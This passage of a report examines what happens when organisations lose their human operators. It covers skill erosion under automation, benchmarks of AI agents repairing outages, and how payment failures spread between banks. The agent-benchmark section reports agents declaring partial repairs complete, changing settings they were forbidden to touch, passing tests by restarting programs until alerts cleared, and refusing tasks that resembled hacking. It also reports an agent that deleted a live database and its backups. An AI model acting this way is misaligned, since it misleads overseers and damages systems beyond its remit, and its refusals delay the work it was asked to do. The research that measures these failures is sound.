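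More than 100 people maintain their own parts of the Linux kernel, but one person, normally Linus Torvalds, merges their changes into the official version. Others did that work for a release in 2018, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity*. In January 2026 the kernel developer Dan Williams submitted a procedure, which he called "a plan for a plan", in case the people in charge of the official version can no longer do the job or hand it over. Senior developers would meet to decide how to manage the official version and would have two weeks to tell the community what happens next, according to It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?*. The procedure, which Torvalds approved, does not name a successor. Because Linux has so many experienced maintainers, the plan mostly has to settle who has authority, which is easier than replacing lost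 knowledge.

### Why a partial loss says little about a total one

Cantor lost about two-thirds of its people and Twitter about four-fifths, and both continued, but it does not follow that a firm could lose nearly everyone and continue, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a firm has many systems, the same number of people understand each one, and departures are random. The chance that a given system loses everyone who understands it is the share of staff lost, raised to the power of the number of people who understood it.

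| People who know a system | 49% of staff gone | 80% of staff gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 80% |
| 2 | 24% | 64% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 17% |

If a firm had 200 systems and eight people for each, which is Google's minimum for an on-call team at one site, the absence rate in the pandemic exercise would leave about one system with nobody, and losing 80% of staff would leave about 34. The harm grows slowly at first and then quickly, so a firm that has coped with losing half its staff has learned little about losing nine-tenths. These figures assume that people leave at random, but real departures are not random. The attack on Cantor struck one office, and friends in a team may resign together, which makes a system more likely to lose all its experts at once. Spreading people across sites and shifts makes this less likely, as it did for Cantor's technology staff.

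Help from outside mattered at least as much as the people who stayed. Cantor had its London office, the banks had the Federal Reserve, and ICANN had staff who could stand in for the experts. None of these cases involved many firms losing their operators at the same time, which would weaken this help when firms most needed it.

Several of these organisations could also stop or postpone work. The bond market closed for two days, and ICANN signed nine months of keys in one session. AWS froze DynamoDB's DNS automation for about a week in 2025. Freezing a system prevents the changes that cause many faults, and Twitter's trouble in March 2023 shows the risk of continuing to make changes with a reduced staff. But a freeze can't last indefinitely, because signatures expire and unpatched flaws accumulate.

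## Studies of skill loss under automation

Cantor Fitzgerald and Twitter knew roughly how many people they had lost, but a headcount doesn't show gradual skill loss because the staff are still there. Researchers have seen it mainly when automation was removed, by accident or on purpose, and people had to work without it.

### Accountants who forgot how to do the accounts

The case closest to a bank's back office is an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) call AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. The researchers went there in 2016 to ask how accountants felt about automation in general. Three experienced accountants told them that they were struggling with a task that software had done for seven years, so the researchers made this problem the subject of their study.

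The task was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, cars and machines lose value. It is hard because the accounts and the tax return follow different rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. With rates invented for this example, its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, while tax law lets it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years the accounts show €20,000 of lost value and the tax return shows €43,750, a gap of €23,750. Somebody has to record such gaps for every asset, every year. If nobody records them for several years, they become very hard to trace.

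AccComp bought software for this in 2008. The accountants typed in prices and chose a method, and the program calculated the figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. The program made so few mistakes that the tax office almost stopped asking questions, and when it did ask, the accountants could get the answer from the program. One accountant recalled pasting these answers into her replies without thinking much about them.

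The loss went unnoticed because nothing failed. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," said the team leader, using the researchers' name for the program. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but stopped checking them, and they rarely looked at the program's explanations of its calculations. Managers had seen some risk, so they appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the rest. Outside training was optional for everyone else, and nobody tested their knowledge. One accountant remembered tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already handled the subject.

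In 2015 senior managers decided to move everything to one central system, which had no function for fixed assets. They did not realise how much the accountants relied on the old program. The accountant who had kept up the knowledge disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, because the staff had not known that the old program did this. Knight Capital had similarly lost track of what its old code would do.

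AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the figures. The accountants then rebuilt the skill by studying tax law and the old program's manual, working backwards from its stored results and solving example cases together. Training became compulsory, and by mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The researchers attribute the decline to two loops. As accountants thought less about the task, they became less able to do it and needed the program more. Meanwhile, the firm saw work finished faster with no visible downside, so it had no reason to enforce training.

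The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, and only four of the firm's staff had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody measured their skill in 2008, so the study relies on their memories. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and probably never learned the harder parts, which is a failure to build skill rather than a loss of it. The earlier *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same firm rather than a second case. Still, the firm's errors are hard to dismiss because outsiders found them.

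### Airline pilots without their navigation computer

Aviation offers better measurements because researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

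Casner and colleagues distinguished hand-eye skill, which is reading the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skill, which is knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether an instrument is wrong. In a 1971 study, newly trained pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their cognitive skill. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether years of automated flying had the same effect.

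The pilots retained their hand-flying skills fairly well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to move the controls turned off, yet most flew accurately that way. They were rusty in places, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying modes while abandoning a landing and climbing away.

Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none had practised it since without the computer's route to refer to. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach the first beacon, but then they lost track of the plan. Only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

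The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about it.

| Failed instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

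Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. When the altimeter or heading indicator was faulty, a correct reading was available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the airspeed test, half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their navigation skill if they follow what the automation is doing. That may be right, but some people may be worse at both concentrating and navigating.

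The study had 16 pilots, so each one changes the percentages by about six points. It had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it shows how badly these pilots navigated but not how much their skills had declined. The test was also harder than a real flight because the copilot was not allowed to point out mistakes.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A 2025 study of Polish doctors by Budzyń and colleagues includes a measurement from before automation, which Casner's study lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four centres found at least one adenoma when working without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced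 it and the three months after. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

The Hospitalist reports that all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the size of the effect surprised the researchers. If the doctors' skill did fade, it faded within three months.

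However, the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Busier doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have used AI. The patients may also have differed, and the study covers only two seasons in one country.

Detection rates fell more at the centres that had started with higher rates, which the researchers saw as evidence that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance alone could also produce this pattern, because a centre that does unusually well for three months will often do less well in the next three.

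A Norwegian trial later tested the question differently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors over 5,013 examinations in three phases: without AI, with AI and without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found growths less often afterwards, and the brackets show the range of values compatible with the data.

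| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later against before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill. The apparent rise among the less experienced doctors mostly disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations, since several doctors with low detection rates did very few in the last phase. The result for the experienced doctors does not rule out harm, because at the low end of the range their detection rate would have dropped from 28% to about 23%.

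Both results may be right, because the studies tested doctors at different points in their use of AI. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others. The Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss fades once doctors have to rely on themselves again. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and if they largely ignored it, they had no reason to lose skill.

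An operator whose automation fails is in the same position as the participants in the Polish study, because the failure comes during ordinary use and leaves no time to get back into practice.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

The pilots and doctors had learned their skills before they used the automation. Newer staff may never learn them, as probably happened to two of AccComp's accountants. Shen and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers, mostly junior, two small tasks using Trio, a code library none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

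The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which probably helped them learn.

People who had the assistant write the code, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, scored below 40% on average. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more. The people who asked only about concepts were also among the fastest.

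Because the assistant was assigned at random, the gap between the two groups is stronger evidence of cause than anything in the other studies. The comparison between ways of using it is weaker evidence, because the programmers chose their own approach, some of the groups had only two to four people, and someone who asks good questions may learn more with any tool. The experiment shows that people can finish a task without learning how it works. It lasted a single session, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what they would know after a year on the job.

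### Do these findings apply to operators?

None of these studies tested people who repair cloud services or payment systems, so any figure for how fast those people lose their skills would be a guess. Their work resembles the jobs studied more closely in some respects than in others.

Payment-operations staff, like the accountants, follow detailed rules that change and handle the cases software cannot match. If a bank's software began to resolve those cases too, its staff could lose the skill unnoticed, as the accountants did. The bank would have less time to recover, though. AccComp had months before anyone complained, and its accountants had well over a year to relearn, while a bank that has stopped posting payments has hours or days. AccComp could also ask the software's maker for help, just as Ulster Bank's Irish business depended on its parent group in 2012.

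Like the pilots, on-call engineers find it hardest to work out which of many readings to believe. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers took 15 minutes to find the alarm that pointed to the cause. The pilots' results suggest that after years of automation, engineers would still notice a fault and know the commands to restart a server, but would be slower to understand what was wrong.

The engineers are in a worse position than the pilots for two reasons. The pilots in the study learned to fly by hand before they relied on computers, and Casner and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for future pilots if training in those skills shrinks. Radio navigation also works much as it did when the pilots learned it, while a cloud service changes every week, so an engineer's knowledge can become outdated even if they forget nothing.

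Engineers who still read the code of the systems they repair also have an advantage. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time, but developers who rely on them miss chances to learn how the code behaves.

A cloud provider could measure skill loss directly by adapting Casner's method. It would put a fault into a copy of a live system, switch off the diagnostic software, and time how long engineers took to find the cause. Repeating this each year, with new faults of similar difficulty, would show whether the engineers were getting slower. Comparing teams that had automated a lot with teams that had automated little would help separate the effect of automation from that of staff turnover, though the teams might differ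 in other ways. Banks could run the same test with a halted overnight batch job.

### How much practice keeps a skill

Automation can leave engineers with little practice at repairs. Suppose a team of eight engineers, Google's minimum for one site, has 16 faults a year that need a person, and the engineers take turns leading the repairs, so each leads two a year. If better automation takes over 14 of the faults, each engineer leads one repair every four years. The pilots in the 1971 study had forgotten much of their cognitive skill after four months. Giving each engineer a turn every four months would take 24 faults a year, so the team would have to stage 22.

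Google's regular on-call shifts would not provide enough practice by themselves, because a quiet shift gives no practice in diagnosis. But a four-month limit may be too strict for engineers with long experience, since the 1971 pilots had only just finished training. Casner and colleagues report that aviation rules allow a longer gap, barring pilots from flying on instruments only after six months without doing so.

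The kind of practice matters as much as the amount. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's refresher courses at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but these pilots handled the simulated failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such courses repeat a few familiar failures, so pilots learn the answers to those and not how to reason about a new one. A bank that rehearses the same switch to its backup site every year may be making the same mistake. Such rehearsals are still useful, since Cantor's regular rotation between data centres worked when it was needed, but they prepare staff only for that one event.

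Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, in flight, in refresher training or on computer-based simulators, which are much cheaper than a full cockpit. AccComp's recovery also suggests that practice helps, since its accountants relearned by working through real cases after an earlier arrangement of one trained expert and optional courses had failed. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not test any method of preventing the loss and leave that to later research.

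This evidence suggests that better explanations from the software are a weaker safeguard. AccComp's program provided explanations, and the accountants felt safer knowing they could look at them, which may have made them less likely to look. Mitchell and colleagues propose that AI agents interrupt users at important moments to make them think, and that employers rotate people off supervision before they tire. Shen and Tamkin's results give some support to the idea that people learn when they have to think a problem through.

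Casner and colleagues also list closer watching of the automation as a possible remedy but, like Bainbridge, doubt that people can do it well for long.

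## Tests of AI agents as replacement operators

If automation erodes people's skills, a company could automate the remaining repairs too. Losing human operators would matter less if AI agents could diagnose and repair outages, and researchers have been publishing tests of that ability since early 2025.

### How the tests work

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built one of the more realistic tests. Each of its 90 problems has four parts:

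1. **A working system.** SREGym starts an application made of many services, such as a small social network or a hotel-booking site, and sends it simulated users. Kubernetes, which starts, connects and restarts programs across many machines, manages the services.
2. **A fault.** SREGym then breaks something, for example with a wrong setting, a bug, a disk error or a surge of traffic. It can also add noise, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves.
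3. **Tools.** The agent can read measurements, logs and traces (records of a request's path through the services), and can type commands that change the system.
4. **Checks.** Another AI model compares the agent's written diagnosis with the real cause, using nine yes-or-no questions. Its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

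*AIOpsLab* (2025) and *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also use live systems with injected faults. According to Clark and colleagues, those tests mostly inject a single application fault into an otherwise quiet system.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests models on recorded data from 335 failures in three companies' software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces. According to *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), the model has to name the time, component and reason for each failure. Because the data is recorded, every model gets the same evidence, but the test can't measure whether a model could repair anything.

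### One task, from failed requests to repair

In one SREGym problem, the social network's user service has the wrong network port, the numbered entry point through which other programs reach it. Suppose the service listens on port 9090 but the settings direct requests to 9999. Both numbers are invented. Users' requests fail because nothing answers at 9999. An agent that solves the problem might go through these steps:

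1. It lists the running services. All of them appear healthy, because the user service has not crashed.
2. It reads the logs and traces of the failed requests, which break off at the user service.
3. It compares the port in the settings with the one the program uses, and submits a diagnosis that names the service and the wrong port.
4. It corrects the setting, checks that requests succeed and reports that it has finished.

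Clark and colleagues found that agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first repair. A harder problem adds a second fault that stops a monitoring program from starting. Users don't notice that fault, so the agent has to recognise that the port fault is more urgent.

Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Sometimes they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit that explanation. Casner's pilots made a similar mistake with their faulty instruments.

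### Scores in 2025 and 2026

AI agents scored low in the first tests. The best system on OpenRCA, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the failures in January 2025, and agents resolved 11.4% of ITBench's operations problems that year. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 34.9%. *DataTrace* (2026) confirms that strong models still solve well under half of the cases.

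Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) adapts ITBench into a diagnosis test on recorded incidents. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any root cause, and loses marks for naming false causes. The best score at launch in May 2026 was 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding repair test and has 20 tasks. After the agent has finished, the checks keep traffic running, and restart the service or repeat the trigger to see whether the repair lasts.

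| Test | What the agent has to do | Best score for a 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Name the cause from recorded data | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ITBench-AA | Name the cause from recorded data | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair a live system | 60.7% (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) |
| Incident-Arena | Repair a live system so that the repair lasts | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

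These percentages come from different tasks and models, so the rows are not a ranking. SREGym's score comes from older models than Incident-Arena's and dropped to 53.7% with noise.

Scores were far higher on one test, Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon found the root cause every time, and several cheaper models scored above 95%. Edge Delta sells monitoring software and wrote the test. The results suggest that agents can do some kinds of diagnosis almost perfectly, but the test probably leaves out the hardest faults, since so many models came close to full marks.

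Flaws in the tests can raise or lower agents' scores. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the fault. They also found that tests requiring an exact label marked correct diagnoses as wrong.

Few tests compare agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test on live databases, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. That gap is much wider than the other scores suggest, and it may depend heavily on which models and tools were tested.

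### The right repair and a failed task

Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts with ten combinations of model and software, allowing an hour for each attempt. Half of the agents took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes, while Google allows an engineer five minutes just to respond to an alarm.

In 1,638 attempts the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped too soon, sometimes while a backlog was still draining and often without cleaning up damage the fault had left, such as duplicate records. In most of the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by raising a limit too far after setting it correctly.

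Agents also rarely recognised when a repair was incomplete. On tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the solution in 595 attempts and declared the task complete in 549 of them. Giving the models more time to reason raised the average score only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

Such leftover damage matters more at a bank. If an agent had restored the RBS group's scheduler in 2012 and reported success, 7 million accounts would still have needed correcting.

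The earlier calculation of a month without repairs gives a rough idea of how much a 64% success rate would help. If an agent instantly repaired 64.3% of the faults in that example's ten services and nobody repaired the others, a payment would have a 59% chance of succeeding after 30 days, instead of 22%, and a 20% chance after 90 days, instead of 1%. The agent would delay the decline by a couple of months but would not stop it.

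The agent could try again when an alarm returned. Three attempts would repair about 95% of the faults if each attempt failed independently, but agents tend to repeat some mistakes. In SREGym's disk-error problem, two different agents blamed the application in every run, and neither ever suggested examining the disk.

### What the tests leave out

**New faults.** People who build a test have to know the fault and its repair in advance, so they cannot include one that nobody understands. The nearest substitute is the set of 13 problems in SREGym with failure types missing from earlier tests. Without noise, Claude Code solved 28% of these and 61% of the problems taken from earlier tests. Some of the 13 are metastable failures. In one, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retry up to 30 times. Agents usually found the retry settings, but none also identified the shortage of capacity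 that kept the overload going. People struggle with such failures too, as AWS's engineers did with the lease collapse in October 2025.

**Undocumented dependencies.** Fu and colleagues chose applications whose documentation was good enough for an operator to know the relevant settings. This criterion would have excluded Knight Capital's router, which contained forgotten code. The code for two of the three applications is public, so models may have seen it in training. Fu and colleagues reduced this advantage by inventing new faults and blocking access to sites that host code.

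In these tests the agent keeps its connection to the AI model, its credentials and its monitoring tools, whereas engineers at AWS and Facebook lost some of their access and tools during the outages described earlier. Fu and colleagues found that models sometimes refused a task because it resembled hacking. Trying again usually solved this, but a refusal during a real outage would delay the repair.

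Nobody loses money when an agent shuts down a test application, but a bank's operators may have to decide whether to let customers spend money that their balances don't show, as the RBS group did. AWS's engineers chose to freeze DynamoDB's DNS automation worldwide. Giving agents the authority to make such decisions is risky. In 448 of the failed attempts at Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to touch. Outside the tests, an AI coding agent deleted a startup's live database and backups in April 2026. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends giving agents more authority only after tests at that level of authority show that systems recover without unacceptable side effects.

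Results from live services could fill some of these gaps. AWS and Microsoft sell operations agents, AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent. Clark and colleagues list both but give no figures on how they perform for customers. The closest thing to a provider's field result in the cases described so far is AWS's own account of using Amazon Q to search logs after an outage, which involved no repair. Providers could publish how many of the problems their agents resolve come back or get worse.

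### When the AI service is down

A company that relies on AI agents for repairs also depends on the systems and services that keep the agents running. According to Schulz, as reported by Virtualization Review, an AI assistant may need a model, a company to host it, cloud computers and networks, login services, credentials and a store of internal knowledge. If one of these fails, the remaining staff may lose the assistant during an outage.

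AI services have much more downtime than the services they would repair are allowed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* (2026) puts Claude's uptime at around 98% for the 90 days to 30 April 2026. That is about 43 hours of downtime, compared with the 13 minutes that a 99.99% target allows over the same period. The figure does not separate complete outages from partial ones.

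The same article describes how outages of GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and reviewing code, disrupted engineers' work. For a month, Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, marked in a journal each day that a GitHub outage hampered his work, and he marked almost every day. On the day he wrote about it, he had been unable to review code for about two hours. GitHub's chief technology officer attributed the strain on the site mainly to the rapid growth of software development by AI agents. GitHub is not an AI model, so Hashimoto's journal is only indirect evidence of what a team would lose without its AI assistant. PYMNTS gives no comparable account from teams that lost access to Claude.

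A team that relies on an AI agent to handle its alarms suddenly loses its operator when the AI service goes down, and gets it back when the service returns. Unlike a resignation, an outage affects every customer of the service at once. If AI outages happened at random, 98% uptime would add few failures. A company with 100 faults a year that needed an agent would face about two of them while the agent was down, whereas an agent with Incident-Arena's best score would fail on about 36.

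An agent can fail for the same reason as the service it is meant to repair, which is a serious danger. Suppose an agent runs in AWS's Northern Virginia region and keeps its notes in DynamoDB. If DynamoDB's address record becomes empty, the agent cannot find its notes. If the agent's server then stops, the control plane may be unable to start another. Even an agent that is still running needs a connection to its model, a valid login and working commands before it can change anything. In a large enough failure, each of these may depend on the service that needs repair.

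If clouds came to need agents for repairs, clouds and agents would depend on each other like the power stations and computers in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. Companies can reduce this dependence by running the agent with a second provider and giving it its own credentials and a separate network connection. They could also keep a backup model on their own machines, but it would be weaker and somebody would have to maintain it. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, passed 31% of attempts at Incident-Arena, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra averaged over the same range of settings. Schulz also advises teams to keep runbooks and contact lists outside the assistant, and to practise recovering systems without it.

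### The case for agents as operators

Agents would avoid several of the losses described earlier. An agent can record every command it runs and why, while the RBS group's staff left no record of the steps they took in earlier scheduler reversals. Agents do not resign, fall ill or forget a skill between outages. A company can run many copies at once, which would have helped the customers who had to repair millions of Windows machines after the CrowdStrike update. A copy in a second region holds the same notes, so one disaster need not destroy both copies.

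AI agents are improving quickly. Averaged over all settings, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of Incident-Arena attempts and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%, at an average cost of $2 per attempt. The tests may understate what an agent could do in a permanent job. In Incident-Arena, the agent has one hour to repair an unfamiliar system with no handover, whereas Google's new engineers prepare for months before they go on call. For a newcomer, 64% is impressive, and an agent that kept notes on a system for a year might do much better.

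Many repairs also do not require deep understanding, and most of the serious Teams incidents were of this kind. In SREGym, agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the cases they had diagnosed wrongly, partly because they kept observing the system and trying something else. An agent could also read a whole program before each change, which might have uncovered Knight's forgotten code. Naur would doubt that reading is enough, but the compiler case he relied on involved human programmers, who had to take in a large program slowly.

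Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies may work faster without providing an independent check. Eight engineers with different experience are less likely to all miss the same problem. An agent can also become unavailable in ways an employee cannot, because its provider may withdraw the model or close the customer's account. Its notes would survive if the company kept its own copy, but they would help only if a person or another agent could use them.

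## Stress models and supervisory scenarios in finance

If neither operators nor AI agents can restore a bank's payments, other banks stop receiving money they were counting on, as they did when Bank of New York lost its connections in September 2001. Economists have since calculated how far such a failure could spread, and supervisors expect firms to prepare for one.

### Three banks in a circle

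Suppose bank A owes bank B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100, and each holds 20 in cash. On a normal day they can settle all 300 of debt with this 60 of cash. A pays B 20, B then has 40 and pays it to C, and C then has 60 and pays it to A. One more round and a final payment of 20 from A to B settle the rest.

Now suppose A's systems fail, so it can receive money but not send it. B has only its own 20 to pay C. C then has 40, which it pays to A, where the cash stops. Only 60 has moved and 240 remains unpaid. No bank is insolvent, because each is owed exactly as much as it owes. B and C are short of liquidity, meaning cash they can use today, because A holds all the cash.

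| What happens | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| All three banks can send | 300 | 0 |
| A cannot send | 60 | 240 |
| A cannot send, and B keeps its 20 as a precaution | 20 | 280 |
| A's systems cannot send, but its staff make one payment of 20 by hand | 120 | 180 |
| A cannot send, and the central bank lends B 80 | 200 | 100 |

The single manual payment doubles the amount settled, because B and C pass the money on. The loan increases the amount settled even more, although B must repay it and is still waiting for A's 100. If every bank held 100 in cash from the start, only A's debt would go unpaid.

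The banks could also settle only the net amounts, as Mastercard does. Each owes 100 and is owed 100, so no bank would need any cash. This kind of netting saves CHIPS members a great deal of cash.

### A large bank that cannot pay for a day

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) applied the same reasoning to the actual payments that banks sent over Fedwire in 2018, about $2.85 trillion a day. Five banks sent almost half of that. For each day, the researchers removed all the payments that one of the five had sent and recalculated the other banks' closing balances.

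They made three main assumptions:

1. The failed bank can receive but not send for a full day. This is realistic, because Fedwire credits a bank's account even if the bank's own systems are down.
2. All other banks keep paying as they did on the real day.
3. A bank counts as impaired if its balance ends the day more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days. If a bank's balance averaged $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, the limit would be $8 billion.

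On average, the failure impaired 6% of institutions. Many of these were large, so together they held 38% of bank assets, excluding the failed bank's. This share ranged from 22% to 55%, depending on which of the five banks failed. In the journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the average at 31% of the network.

A bank counted as impaired in these percentages has not necessarily stopped making payments. The bank in the example would still have $7.9 billion to make them with. The one-day result shows how many banks would have unusually little cash at closing time, a much less severe condition than collapse.

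If the large bank stayed down for five days and the others kept sending payments, an average of 37% of institutions would use up their reserves, the money they keep at the Federal Reserve. The sum needed to bring impaired banks back to their limits would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. Eisenbach and colleagues expect the authorities to step in before then, so the $1 trillion is an estimate of how much help banks would need.

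Other banks would probably not keep paying as usual either. In a second version, a bank stops sending payments for the rest of the day once the gap between what it has sent and received exceeds its largest gap of the year. This raised the number of impaired banks only slightly, because a bank that keeps its cash protects itself while harming the next one, as B does in the circle. But many more payments went unmade, and their value could exceed two and a half times daily US GDP.

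The damage also depends on the date, and on the worst days for each bank the impact was about 63% above average. Attackers or strikers might choose such a day, but the timing of an epidemic would not be deliberate. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, repeated the exercise with data from 2020. The average impact, now weighted by payments instead of assets, was about 40%. It reached about 60% in early March, during the market turmoil over the pandemic, and fell as the Federal Reserve supplied banks with more money. The same loss of operators would therefore do more harm in a financial panic than in a quiet month.

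The 2020 paper also examined failures that start elsewhere. If a supplier that served several large and medium-sized banks went down, banks holding an average of 60% of assets would be impaired. If CHIPS failed, its members could no longer net their payments and would have to send the full amounts over Fedwire. The extra payments would average about three times the reserves they hold.

### A real failure at a supplier

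Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, studied a real attack that can be compared with these calculations. Attackers broke into a company that supplied core banking services, and the company took its computers offline to limit the damage. More than 50 institutions could no longer send Fedwire payments in their usual way. The outage lasted several days. The researchers had confidential payment records and the list of affected customers, but they do not name the company or give the dates.

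The customers could not switch to another supplier because competing systems do not work together and keeping a second one ready would have cost too much. They used Fedwire's slower routes instead. Staff could enter payments on a website or phone the Federal Reserve, usually with no more than three payments per call. For both routes, a bank must authorise people in advance, and they must prove their identity with tokens or keywords.

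Sending payments by phone takes many people. If a bank sends 3,000 payments a day and staff handle three in each five-minute call, they would need to make 1,000 calls. That is about 83 hours of work, or a full working day for ten people. The affected banks therefore sent larger payments first, as the Federal Reserve recommends, which kept more money moving through the system.

On the first day of the outage, 74% of the customers sent at least one payment, compared with the 93% who would have done so on a normal day, and they started late. More than 6% did not send payments again until the outage was over. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and the customers sent 13% of that day's payment value after the normal close at 6:30 p.m.

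Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the outage cut the value of customers' payments on the first day by 46% compared with other banks. These customers normally accounted for only 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, so the outage disrupted about 0.32% of it. Without any fallback, the whole 0.7% would have stopped, so they conclude that preparation and official help cut the damage by more than half.

That conclusion may be too favourable for the first day. The customers' payments that day were 72% lower in value than a week earlier. By that measure, 0.5% of Fedwire's value was disrupted, and the fallback preserved less than a third of the customers' usual payments. The 46% figure comes from a statistical model that uses the logarithm of payments between each pair of banks. Zero has no logarithm, so the model may have left out some of the worst cases, the pairs that exchanged nothing that day.

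The outage also affected banks that did not use the supplier, because they received less money. For each additional percentage point of incoming payments that a bank normally got from the supplier's customers, its total incoming payments fell by 0.7% on the first day. Small banks with low reserves were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Some larger banks borrowed from other banks, and the largest drew on their reserves. They also used the extra evening hours, and the disruption did not spread further.

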